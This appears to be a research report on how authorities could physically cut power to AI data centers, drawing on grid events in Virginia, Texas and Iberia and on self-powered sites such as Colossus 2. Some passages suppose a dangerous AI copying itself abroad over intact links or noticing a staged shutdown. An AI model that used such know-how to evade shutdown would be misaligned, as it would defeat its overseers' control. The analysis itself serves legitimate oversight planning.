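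A similar event followed on 17 February 2025, when about 40 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power. Afterward, Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, told Blunt and Hiller that the losses had caused concern but no emergency. He wondered what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts were lost at once.

### The disturbance of July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and about 3,800 megawatts of data center demand left the grid. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes it as the largest such transfer in PJM's history. Dominion said that it had not disconnected anyone. Its spokesperson said that the sites' own controls had moved them to backup "for a very short period of time", as quoted in theenergynewsbeat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But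 Sends A Huge Warning*.

McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that people could feel the voltage disturbance from Washington to Chicago. The evidence came from Ting Labs, which has a network of 1.4 million sensors. Its customers in Northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and odd noises from their refrigerators and air conditioners. In *Three Points on One Interconnection*, the grid blogger kilovar1959 shows that the frequency rose to almost 60.1 hertz on a home monitor in Virginia and also rose on his own monitor in Ohio. The increase was about twice that of 2024, though still well within what power plants tolerate.

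Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC's standards allow. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

The demand left the grid in two waves. The line failure set off the first, of 2,970 megawatts. Losing that much demand pushed up the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of data centers to switch to backup power. (The waves add up to more than the total, perhaps because some sites had already begun to return.) A utility that deliberately cut off several large sites in the same area could set off a similar second wave among data centers it hadn't meant to cut off, and so lose more demand than it had planned for.

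### Cutting power in stages

The 2026 event suggests that grid safety is a weak objection to disconnecting a single AI campus. A campus of one or two gigawatts is much smaller than the load PJM lost without warning, and in a deliberate cut the operators would know the time and size in advance and could turn down power plants to match. It is also below the roughly 2,600 megawatts that ERCOT estimates Texas could lose at once without risking system failure, according to Blunt and Hiller. The margin would be smaller on a mild spring night, when fewer plants are running and the campus makes up a larger share of demand.

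The objection becomes serious if a government wants to shut down many sites at once. To take 10 gigawatts of data centers off the Texas grid without exceeding ERCOT's limit, operators would have to disconnect them in at least four steps. If they waited nine minutes between steps, the time PJM needed to recover, the last sites would lose grid power about 27 minutes after the first. A trillion-weight model could be sent over a 10-gigabit link in about the same time. Cautious operators would use smaller steps and take longer.

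Spreading the cuts across different regions would help only partly. It would reduce high voltage, which is mostly a local problem. But frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada, so losses of demand in Virginia and Ohio would combine to raise it.

A better plan would use the backup generators. The grid is at risk only while the data centers are disconnecting from it. Once they are running on generators, stopping the generators doesn't affect anyone else's supply. Officials could therefore cut the network links, move the data centers onto generators in stages over half an hour or more, and then have people at every site stop the generators and open the battery breakers at the same moment, which would turn off the computers. This would need trained people with keys at each building. The staged transfer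 would also give some warning to a system that was monitoring the power equipment, although a system cut off from the network could do less with that warning.

Operators would also have to manage how data centers reconnect. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC warned that large blocks of demand could cause new problems if they returned uncontrolled, and asked for agreed limits on how fast a site reconnects. Egan and Choi (2026) of PJM note that FERC, the federal energy regulator, asked in an order of 18 June 2026 whether PJM needs rules on how quickly large sites may change their demand and how they restore it. Slow reconnection would also help investigators, who will want to secure one building before the next one powers up.

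### NERC's highest alert

NERC issued its alert about large loads on 4 May 2026, between the second and third Virginia events. It was the third Level 3 alert in the organization's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to data centers dropping load, or making it oscillate, within seconds, which left operators little or no time to respond. Background material from NERC (2026) adds that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses.

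NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven "Essential Actions" for grid operators, utilities and planners. They had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalize them for not carrying out the actions. The actions are meant to keep the grid stable, but some would also help anyone who had to cut power to an AI site.

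Planners should ask each data center about its UPS settings, its on-site generation, and when and at what voltage it would reconnect. Operators would need this information to stage a shutdown, and much of it is missing or poor. Malik cites a NERC finding that about three quarters of the models for more than 33 gigawatts of operating data centers could not represent how the sites behave during a disturbance. An operator using those models to simulate a mass disconnection could easily miss a second wave.

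Planners should also ask what a site is for, such as AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and should review it again if the owner converts it to a significantly different use. The owner's answer might show that a cryptocurrency mining site has become an AI training site, which a meter reading would not. The answer would give only a category, so it would not identify a particular model or show that the model was dangerous, but officials could use it to decide which buildings to ask about first.

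Under the seventh action, grid operators should set up direct contact with data centers and issue instructions by voice or through their remote control systems to prevent emergencies. NERC had already recommended that data centers comply with such instructions. An official with legal authority from another source could use the same channel to order a shutdown. As of August 2026, however, data centers were not registered with NERC or subject to its standards, as PJM points out, so a site that ignored an instruction would not be breaking a NERC rule.

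That is likely to change. NERC proposes to register computing sites of 20 megawatts or more that connect at 60,000 volts or above and contain more than 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The threshold is far lower than the one in Texas, and Savalia notes that it would cover many leased data centers. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest transfer, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards by the end of the year. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

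PJM wants data centers to stay connected through brief faults, as Texas now requires. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said after the July event that the sites were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. PJM (2026) filed a proposal on 16 November that would apply to data centers and other large computing sites. A September draft from PJM (2026) gave sites already under development until November 2027 or a year after they start operating, whichever was later. It also let PJM demand faster compliance from existing sites that were contributing to instability. Savalia concedes that some existing equipment cannot meet such requirements and that some changes would take years.

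The new rules would leave the batteries and generators in place, but they would make a deliberate cut safer for others on the grid. If nearby data centers could tolerate a short rise in voltage, a utility could disconnect one dangerous site with much less risk that other data centers drawing a thousand megawatts would also disconnect.

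## How data centers fared in Winter Storm Uri and the 2025 Iberian blackout

The Virginia data centers ran on backup power for hours at most, and the region around them was working normally, so fuel trucks could reach them and staff could drive home. Two other events tested backup power under much worse conditions: Winter Storm Uri, which led to days of forced blackouts in Texas in February 2021, and the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025. Most of the data centers whose operators have described these events kept running, while many of the phones, water systems and public services around them failed.

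### Who lost power in Texas

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, power plants across Texas were freezing or running short of gas. At 1:20 a.m. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered utilities to disconnect the first 1,000 megawatts of customers, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Plants kept failing, and the grid's frequency fell so low that operators needed more than four minutes to raise it. If they had taken nine, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have shut off automatically. By 7 p.m. utilities had disconnected 20,000 megawatts, and the ordered outages went on for over 70 hours.

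More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

The utilities chose which circuits to disconnect and tried to spare those that served critical customers, such as hospitals, police and fire stations, water plants and homes with life-sustaining equipment. Businesses had to notify their utility to get this protection, and FERC and NERC found that most of the gas facilities they surveyed didn't have it. Utilities therefore cut power to some of the wells and processing plants that supplied fuel to power stations. FERC and NERC could not work out how much gas was lost this way, because the storm was also bringing down power lines.

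Utilities normally rotate a blackout so that each area loses power for only a short time. In Texas, they had to reserve circuits carrying at least 25 percent of demand for automatic disconnection in case the frequency plunged. They also set aside critical circuits, which left too few to rotate a cut of 20,000 megawatts. Some customers went without power for days while others never lost it.

A data center's chance of losing grid power therefore depended partly on its neighbors and tenants. DCD's *How data centers survived the Texas storm* (2021) reports that the data center operator Digital Realty lost power for 10 to 14 hours at a time at some Houston sites and 6 to 12 hours at some in Dallas. Other sites in Dallas and Austin "never even saw a flicker". Nobody asked another operator, FiberTown, to take its data center in Bryan off the grid, because the building housed emergency services.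 The local 911 call center had failed and moved to a backup call center below the computers, and rescue coordinators there sent help to people trapped in freezing homes.

Under Senate Bill 6, Texas utilities now prepare to disconnect large new sites individually, but disconnecting a building would still cut power to any rescuers inside it.

### Diesel on icy roads

Every operator that DCD interviewed had at least 48 hours of diesel on site. That was enough for most of them because grid power returned between outages. The average household outage was 42 hours, according to a University of Houston study that DCD cites. A data center with 48 hours of diesel would have had little fuel left after going that long without any grid power.

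Data centers had difficulty getting more fuel for their generators. Texas had plenty of diesel, but Data Center Knowledge reports that blackouts had stopped the pumps that load it into trucks and that ice had closed many roads. One operator ran all of its Texas sites on generators for two days. Its usual suppliers had no fuel or could not promise to deliver in time, and it eventually found some out of state.

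Digital Realty had a contract with a national supplier, Foster Fuels, that guaranteed a truck within 24 hours. A convoy from Louisiana arrived shortly before the deadline. When the company later sent trucks from Houston to Dallas, they had to travel at about five miles an hour. A Digital Realty manager told Data Center Knowledge that the company had the same priority with its supplier as the federal emergency agency and the Defense Department.

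Officials trying to shut down a data center would want fuel trucks turned back. In Texas, suppliers did all they could for their best customers and still nearly missed a deadline. Without their help, a site would have had only the fuel in its tanks, so a data center probably couldn't run as long against the authorities' wishes as the Texas sites could during the storm.

Uri also provides little evidence about how long a large AI campus could run on backup generators. Netrality's building in Houston held 65,000 gallons of fuel, which the company said would last seven to ten days. At the usual rate of about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, that implies a load of only 4 to 5.5 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site would burn the same amount in a little over nine hours. A 500-megawatt campus would need about 105 tankers a day, or one every 14 minutes, and they probably could not have got through on the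 roads that week. Without those deliveries, a campus at full load would have shut down soon after its stored fuel ran out.

The longest generator run that an operator has reported was at TRG Datacenters, a small company. According to its *100% Uptime During Storm Uri*, its Houston site switched to generators on 14 February, before it had to, and stayed on them until 19 February. The company had topped up the site's fuel tanks and parked a reserve tanker there.

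### Staff, water and a supercomputer without generators

TRG had also brought in a team the day before to live at the site. FiberTown was less prepared, and some people got stuck there because driving home was too dangerous. Both operators therefore had people next to the generators when outsiders would have struggled to reach the buildings. Officials trying to switch off a site in those conditions would have needed the cooperation of the staff already there.

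Many data centers also need a steady supply of water because their cooling systems evaporate it. Water mains broke across Texas and treatment plants shut down, according to Data Center Knowledge. DCD's *Evoque, Equinix, DataBank and more weather Texas storm* reports that Evoque, another operator, filled its cooling-water tanks before the storm. The cold weather would have reduced the need for cooling. A long blackout in a Texas August could be much harder to withstand, and lack of water might stop a site that still had diesel.

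The Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin, which runs supercomputers for researchers, had no diesel generators, but its utility treated it as critical infrastructure and never cut it off. The staff chose to reduce its demand because so many homes had no power. Over 24 hours from Monday morning, they switched machines off as their computing jobs finished. Demand fell from about 6 megawatts to less than 1, and they kept it there until Friday morning.

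This is the closest thing in either event to people deliberately shutting down a large computing site, and it went smoothly because they controlled the machines and wanted to shut them down. They had to keep one pump running so that water in the cooling pipes would not freeze, and pipes did burst in another university building across the street. Many AI servers also use liquid cooling, so an order to shut down such a site in freezing weather should let the pumps keep running, provided that someone has physically disconnected the computers from the pumps' power supply.

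Semiconductor manufacturers in Texas had to shut down, according to DCD. A chip factory typically has backup power for safety equipment but not for production, so it stops making chips when it loses grid power. A utility therefore has far more control over a factory that makes AI chips than over a data center that uses them and has full backup generation.

### The data centers that failed

Some Texas data centers went down during Winter Storm Uri. Austin's city data center was off for several hours. The bus company Greyhound couldn't sell tickets, and the website of California's Medi-Cal health program failed because of trouble at a data center in Dallas. The health technology company Availity lost its main network when its provider's switch from grid to backup power failed.

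Chris Brown of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, told Data Center Knowledge that some generators failed to start during Winter Storm Uri. Extreme cold can weaken the batteries that start the engines, and some diesel had begun to gel. Other operators had trouble with their cooling. These failures came from poor preparation for the cold, so an official cutting power to halt an AI could not count on them at a well-maintained site.

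Nobody knows how common these data center failures were. The companies that lost service announced it because their customers had noticed, but Data Center Knowledge could not identify the data center operators responsible. Operators whose data centers kept running were happy to be interviewed. One of them, Equinix, runs the Infomart building in Dallas, through which much of the region's internet traffic passes. A customer, the content delivery company Akamai, heard that Infomart had only 12 to 16 hours of fuel left and began moving its traffic elsewhere. Equinix said it had kept customers regularly informed. The building kept power, but even a large customer with equipment inside could not be sure how much fuel was left.

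### Ninety seconds in Spain

In Texas, operators cut power to some customers to keep the grid from collapsing. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed completely before operators could do this in an orderly way. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. The report attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators disconnecting in Spain (ENTSO-E, 2026).

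The first generators tripped shortly after 12:32 p.m. Spanish time. As they disconnected, the frequency fell and the voltage rose, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. When the frequency reached 48 hertz, against a normal 50 in Europe, automatic equipment began disconnecting customers. Disconnecting customers helps correct a low frequency but, as in Virginia, raises the voltage, which was already too high. The grid collapsed within about 90 seconds after the cascade began. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, which was all the demand in both countries, according to Digital Substation's summary of the final report.

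Grid operators used power plants that can start without outside electricity to energize small separate grids, called black-start islands, and then joined these together. Eight of these islands were running in Spain by 3:30 p.m., according to Power Peak Digest. The transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. in Portugal and 4 a.m. in Spain (both Spanish time), about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. Some customers waited longer for their power to return.

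The Uptime Institute's standard requires data centers to store 12 hours of fuel. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, note that a Spanish site with only 12 hours of fuel would have stopped four hours before the grid returned unless someone refueled it. Of the eight major grid failures they list, four left some customers without power for more than 12 hours. Cutting grid power would stop a site that just met the standard much sooner than it would stop the Texas sites with two days of fuel.

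### How the networks failed

The internet did not go down all at once. The table combines the grid's recovery with measurements from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and from other companies and researchers. All times are Spanish local time.

| Time on 28–29 April | Electricity | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33 p.m. | Both national grids collapse | Internet traffic drops by about 60 percent in Spain and half in Portugal |
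| Next two hours | No general supply | Mobile networks still work; people turn to their phones for news |
| About 5:30 p.m. | Supply returning in parts of Spain | Traffic about 80 percent below the previous week in Spain and 90 percent in Portugal |
| After 6 p.m. | Restoration continues | More Portuguese networks disappear from the internet |
| About 8 p.m. | Restoration continues | Mobile disruption reaches its worst point |
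| 12:22 a.m. | Portuguese transmission grid restored | Local networks still recovering |
| 4 a.m. | Spanish transmission grid restored | Local networks still recovering |

Much of the first drop in internet traffic came from homes and offices, where routers and computers had no power. Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain* (2025) shows that the number of address blocks of the main type that Portugal's networks announced to the rest of the internet initially fell by only about 1.2 percent. Most of the network equipment was still on, but few people could reach it. More addresses disappeared after 6 p.m., and Cloudflare thinks this may have been because backup power was running out.

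Mobile networks failed more slowly. Traffic on one network of the Portuguese operator MEO more than doubled after the power went out, then fell to about half its normal level over several hours. Manuela Coutinho, who runs MEO's operations center, said that most of its sites could run for at least six hours and that the core network never went down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*. Refueling was a bottleneck, and MEO needed help from the civil protection authorities. Other Portuguese operators were less prepared. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* describes large differences between them in how many customers stayed connected.

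Satellite internet was only a partial alternative. Kentik, a company that measures network traffic, found that Starlink's service in Spain was also affected from 6:11 p.m. until 6:21 the next morning. The blackout also disrupted internet service in Morocco, where the provider Orange depended on connections through Spain and Portugal.

### The data centers and the links between them

Equinix said its data centers in both countries ran on emergency systems throughout (BeBeez). Vodafone Spain reported late on the day of the blackout that its data centers and control centers were still operating (TelecomTV, *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*). These are the companies' own accounts, but traffic measurements broadly support them.

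The best measurements come from four of the peninsula's largest internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another, usually inside data centers. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic there fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes but never stopped, and then settled at the level of an ordinary night. *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out*, from emergenCITY, the German research center where Hohlfeld works, adds that traffic from gaming and business services almost vanished, while traffic passing through the region to other places held up well.

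The networks that connected people failed long before the ones that connected data centers, so a regional blackout like this would not isolate an AI system running in a data center. A system in Madrid could have lost most of its Spanish users within minutes and kept serving customers in Germany or Brazil. If it was trying to copy itself abroad, it would probably have found spare capacity on the long-distance links, because ordinary traffic at the exchanges had fallen to overnight levels.

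One large data center lost power in parts of its building when its diesel generators began to fail hours into the blackout. Hohlfeld found that this disrupted internet routing worldwide more than the collapse of two national grids had. The routes had survived the grid collapse because the equipment was on backup power, and they failed when the backup power ran out.

Nobody had reported this failure before the researchers found it in their data, and their study appeared in April 2026, a year after the blackout. Hohlfeld's summary doesn't name the building. The lack of earlier reports is a strong reason to suspect that other failures have gone unreported, especially at sites with too little traffic for outsiders to notice. The researchers want independent audits of data centers' resilience. Audits would also tell a government how long a particular site could run without grid power, which it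 cannot reliably learn from the operator's publicity.

### Organizing a shutdown in a blackout

In both emergencies, people lost services they needed while computers in well-supplied buildings kept running. In Texas, cities told over 14 million people to boil their water. The Texas Tribune (2021) describes health facilities near Houston that had no running water for three days, so staff carted drums of water between buildings to flush toilets. After Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps. A government that blacked out a region to stop an AI system would therefore harm its own population well before it stopped a data center with two days of fuel.

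A blackout would also make it harder to stop the generators, because people have to find the right buildings, call the operators and get to the gates. In Spain and Portugal, they would have had perhaps two hours of fairly dependable mobile service to make those calls. Trains had stopped, and Spain deployed 30,000 police officers to keep order, according to Offshore Technology (2025). That would have left fewer officers to send to data centers.

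These problems depend on how widely the power is off. If a utility disconnects only one site, the phones and roads nearby keep working, and officials can send people to the generators immediately. Officials should therefore cut power as narrowly as they can. But if a blackout has already begun, whether an AI system or something else caused it, they would need radios or other communications that don't depend on public networks to reach the people with keys at each site.

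## Data centers beside their own power plants in Memphis and Pennsylvania

Some of the newest AI sites run on their own generation all the time, unlike the data centers in Virginia, Texas and Spain, which switched to their own generators because the grid had failed. Engineers call this "behind the meter" supply, because the power plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter and the electricity need not cross the public grid. A utility that opened its breakers at one of these sites might cut off very little of the site's power.

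### The turbines behind Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a data center in the south of Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot, Grok. Most of its electricity comes from gas turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney (2026), in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, explains that the grid could not deliver enough power as soon as the company wanted it, so the company brought in turbines on trailers. (Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI earlier in 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.)

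The plant has grown quickly. The NAACP, a civil rights organization that is suing xAI, alleges that the site had at least 27 turbines in April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). By July, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 turbines, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. Gaffney puts the plant's capacity that month at about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the largest power plants in the state.

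The Daily Memphian newspaper reported in January 2026 that almost none of the power for Colossus 2's computers came from the wider grid (quoted in League of Women Voters, 2026). According to *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* (Tom's Hardware), the older Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was to receive 150 megawatts from the local utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority, with another 150 megawatts of batteries as backup. The utility could therefore cut off a large part of Colossus 1's supply, but almost none of Colossus 2's.

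Colossus 2 also has hundreds of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, next to the building. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas, who runs the energy-project tracking firm Cleanview, describes a Meta site in Ohio where 176 Megapacks will hold 678 megawatt-hours. At that ratio, 100 Megapacks hold about 385 megawatt-hours. If they were full when the turbines stopped, they could run a 500-megawatt site for about 46 minutes, or one 2.5-megawatt power pod for six days. Operators usually keep such batteries only partly charged, so the real times would be shorter, but still much longer than the few minutes an ordinary data center's batteries last.

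### The clean-air lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 for building and running the Southaven plant without air permits. Mississippi's environmental department had told the company in July 2025 that it didn't need permits, because each turbine would stay on its trailer and so counted as "mobile" and "temporary". The state lets such turbines run for up to 12 months. It later gave some of them five more months because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

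On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules and let the lawsuit continue. She has not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines while the case goes on. More than six months after the lawsuit began, no court had ordered xAI to switch off any turbines.

The case could take much longer. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), expects appeals on the main legal questions. In August, xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Once that plant is running, the company will have the permits that the NAACP says it lacks, and the lawsuit will no longer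 be a way to cut the power.

In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. In support, Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, declared that Grok is one of only four proprietary frontier models that can currently support national security work. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, he also said that his department relies on a version of Grok for intelligence and for choosing targets. DiGangi (2026) reports in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the military used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran.

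The Defense Department is an xAI customer, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its evidence also supports the importance of Grok better than that of Colossus 2. If the military's copies of Grok run elsewhere, switching off Colossus 2 would delay the next version but leave the current one working.

Brown decided on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it, and that its national security concerns were irrelevant. Those concerns may matter more when she rules on the injunction, because a judge considering one normally weighs the public interest.

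A department that uses a model in combat would have a strong reason to oppose switching it off. It would also be in a good position to notice if the model began to misbehave, and it might hold the most persuasive evidence in any dispute about whether the model was dangerous. Officials who wanted to shut down Colossus 2 would probably need to convince the Defense Department before going to a judge.

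### What it takes to run as an island

Island operation means running a site on its own generation with no connection to the wider grid. The site's operator has to do the work of a grid operator, starting with keeping the frequency steady. The Virginia event of July 2026 hardly changed the grid's frequency because power plants across the eastern United States shared the disturbance. At an islanded site, the site's own generators would have to absorb any disturbance.

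If a training run on an islanded site pauses to save a checkpoint and demand falls by 200 megawatts within a second, the turbines speed up. Their controls reduce the fuel, but that takes seconds, and a turbine that turns too fast shuts itself down to avoid damage. Batteries can respond within milliseconds, absorbing the surplus while the turbines slow down and returning it when the GPUs start work again. Thomas finds large batteries even in projects that use some of the fastest gas engines, which can go from zero to full output in about seven seconds.

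Generators also break down, so the site needs spare ones that can take over immediately. Many small units are better than a few big ones. The 69 turbines at Southaven average about 26 megawatts each, so losing one reduces the plant's capacity by 1.5 percent. A site with a single 400-megawatt turbine would lose all its power whenever that turbine failed.

Finally, an islanded site must be able to restart without outside electricity, which is called a black start. Some Spanish power plants did this in 2025. A small engine or a battery starts first and powers the pumps and controls of the larger generators. Many gas engines can black start without extra equipment. The operators then reconnect the computers a block at a time, because too much demand at once would stall the running generators.

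A data center that runs only on its own power plant is easier to black out than one with a grid connection. If someone switched off the batteries during a training run, the next swing in demand might trip the turbines as well. But the site's designers have planned for a restart, and staff could have it running again soon afterward. To keep it off, people would have to lock the gas valves shut and disconnect the starting equipment.

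### Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

The power company Talen Energy built a data center campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania and sold the campus to Amazon in March 2024 for $650 million. The plant's two reactors can produce about 2,500 megawatts. Amazon was to take up to 960 megawatts through cables running directly from the plant to the campus, an arrangement known as "behind the meter."

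PJM, the regional grid operator, asked the federal regulator FERC to approve a change to the plant's connection agreement that would raise the campus's permitted load from 300 to 480 megawatts. Two large utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying for it, which could cost other customers up to $140 million more a year.

The utilities had a good technical argument that the campus would still have been connected to the grid, even though it would have been behind the meter. The Susquehanna generators turn in step with every other generator on the eastern grid, so if demand at the campus suddenly changed, power plants in other states would help keep the frequency steady.

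FERC rejected the change by two votes to one on 1 November 2024. The majority found that PJM had not shown why this connection needed terms different from the standard ones. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, calling the decision a step backward for reliability and national security. FERC upheld its decision in April 2025.

In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a larger deal, for 1,920 megawatts through 2042. The local utility, PPL, would deliver the electricity over the public grid, and Amazon would pay the usual transmission charges. The companies planned to switch to this arrangement in spring 2026.

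On 18 December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules unreasonable because they were unclear about how a data center beside a power plant could get service, and it told PJM to offer new kinds of grid connection. A co-located data center can now choose to reserve only the grid power it expects to need, and it can accept a supply that PJM may interrupt. As with the Texas wind-farm order, the right to interrupt covers only power from the grid, so electricity from the plant next door could keep flowing.

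These decisions were about cost and reliability, but they also affect who could switch the campus off. The original design would have put the cables and switches between the reactors and the computers on the power plant's side of the meter. Under the revised deal, the supply passes through the utility's equipment, so the utility can cut it. Like the sites in Virginia, Amazon's campus would then fall back on whatever batteries and generators it has.

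### Why a nuclear plant needs the grid

Reactors need electricity even after they shut down, because pumps must carry away the heat that the fuel keeps giving off. This heat is at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output, and it is still more than 1 percent an hour later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires a plant to have on-site emergency generators and a supply from the grid, normally through two independent circuits. If both circuits fail, the operators typically have about a day to restore one before they must begin shutting the reactor down.

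A sudden, complete separation from the grid would normally stop the plant much sooner. Susquehanna would be producing 2,500 megawatts, with only the campus and the plant's own pumps left to use the power. The reactors could not reduce their output fast enough, so protective systems would stop the turbines and then the reactors within seconds. Some reactors in other countries can drop to a low output and supply only themselves. US plants generally don't operate this way, and they also cannot restart without outside power (a black start).

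Disconnecting the whole plant from the grid would therefore have stopped Amazon's direct supply under the original design, but PJM would have lost 2,500 megawatts of generation, and the reactors' cooling would have depended on emergency diesel generators. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, three reactors melted down after an earthquake cut the grid supply and a tsunami flooded most of the generators. Opening the switches between the plant and the campus would have been a much safer way to stop the computers.

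### What can stop a site that doesn't need the utility

Officials would have several ways to cut the power at a site with its own plant, but most are slow and legally intended for purposes other than shutting down computers.

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas supply | Pipeline company or gas utility | Minutes after someone closes the valve; possibly days to get an order | Batteries and stored gas |
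| Air permits | State environmental agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), courts | Usually months; an EPA emergency order can take effect at once | Covers pollution only |
| Nuclear license order | NRC | The order can take effect at once; the reactors stop within seconds or hours | The computers may switch to grid power |
| Fuel trucks | Fuel suppliers, police | Hours or days, depending on the tanks | Useless against pipeline gas or a reactor |
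| Order to the plant's owner | A court, or an official with emergency powers | Minutes, if the owner obeys | The owner may be the AI company |

Closing the gas valve is the closest substitute for opening the utility's breaker. Simple gas turbines burn roughly 10 cubic feet of gas per kilowatt-hour, so 1,775 megawatts of them would use about 18 million cubic feet an hour at full output. Very few sites could store enough gas to sustain that for long. The valve at a site's metering station affects only that site, and closing it can stop hundreds of generators. Meta's planned site in El Paso, Texas, will have 813 generators, which would be impractical to switch off one by one.

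Gas law has much the same gap as electricity law. Under the Natural Gas Act, an interstate pipeline company generally needs FERC's permission to abandon service to a customer. The federal pipeline safety agency can order a dangerous pipeline closed without first holding a hearing, but only if the danger comes from the pipeline itself. The President's emergency powers over gas are for shortages.

States can do more before a site opens. New Mexico blocked a pipeline planned for a 2.45-gigawatt plant meant to power an OpenAI and Oracle data center project. Thomas calls this a major setback and thinks the project will probably miss its 2027 target. A state that refused a pipeline because of what the data center would run might face a legal challenge, but it would have time to argue the case.

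The Southaven lawsuit shows how slowly courts resolve disputes over air permits. The Clean Air Act has a faster procedure, which lets the EPA order a source of pollution to stop if it presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment". The order takes effect immediately and can last 60 days. But the EPA would have to show that the exhaust caused the endangerment, and the plant powering a dangerous AI system may be clean.

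The NRC's power is broader. It can suspend a license with immediate effect, and the Atomic Energy Act lets it give instructions that promote "the common defense and security". The NRC closed another Pennsylvania plant, Peach Bottom, in March 1987 after finding operators asleep in the control room. A lawyer could try to argue that these powers cover an AI emergency, although Congress was thinking of nuclear material. Shutting down Susquehanna would no longer cut off Amazon's campus, because the campus could keep drawing electricity from other power plants through the grid.

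Blocking fuel trucks works against diesel generators but not against a power plant supplied by pipeline. It would also be slow to affect a nuclear reactor, which needs new fuel only about every two years.

Ordering the plant's owner to cut the power is the quickest method, because the staff can stop the turbines from the control room. At some sites, a separate company owns the plant. The pipeline company Williams is building the gas plants for Meta's sites in Ohio, so a court could order Williams to stop the power even if Meta refused to cooperate. At Southaven, an xAI subsidiary owns the plant, so the order would go to the same people who run the computers.

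Federal electricity law is even less useful at an islanded site than at a leased data center. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which grants emergency authority over grid attacks, covers the bulk-power system and probably doesn't reach a plant with no connection to it. The cables from Southaven cross a state line, which would usually bring them under FERC, but the Act exempts lines that carry electricity "consumed wholly by the transmitter". xAI could argue that this exemption applies because it is sending power to itself.

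The state line also divides responsibility, because Mississippi regulates the turbines while the building, batteries and computers are in Tennessee. If Tennessee officials wanted to use the gas supply or the air permits to stop the computers, they would have to ask Mississippi officials, who have so far wanted the turbines to run.

### Sixty-two generators in New Jersey

Officials cannot shut off generators that they don't know about. In December 2025, inspectors from New Jersey's environmental department saw no generators at a data center that DataOne was building in Vineland. When they returned on 29 July 2026, they found 62, each with a capacity of 1,982 kilowatts, according to CBS News' *New Jersey hits Vineland data center with over $1 million fine* (2026). The state requires a permit for any generator of 37 kilowatts or more, and DataOne had no permits.

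Together the generators could produce about 123 megawatts. The site gets only about 5 megawatts from the local utility, according to Cleanview. If the utility had cut off that power in July, the generators could have kept almost everything running, because the computers there were using or ready to use about 50 megawatts, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI (2026).

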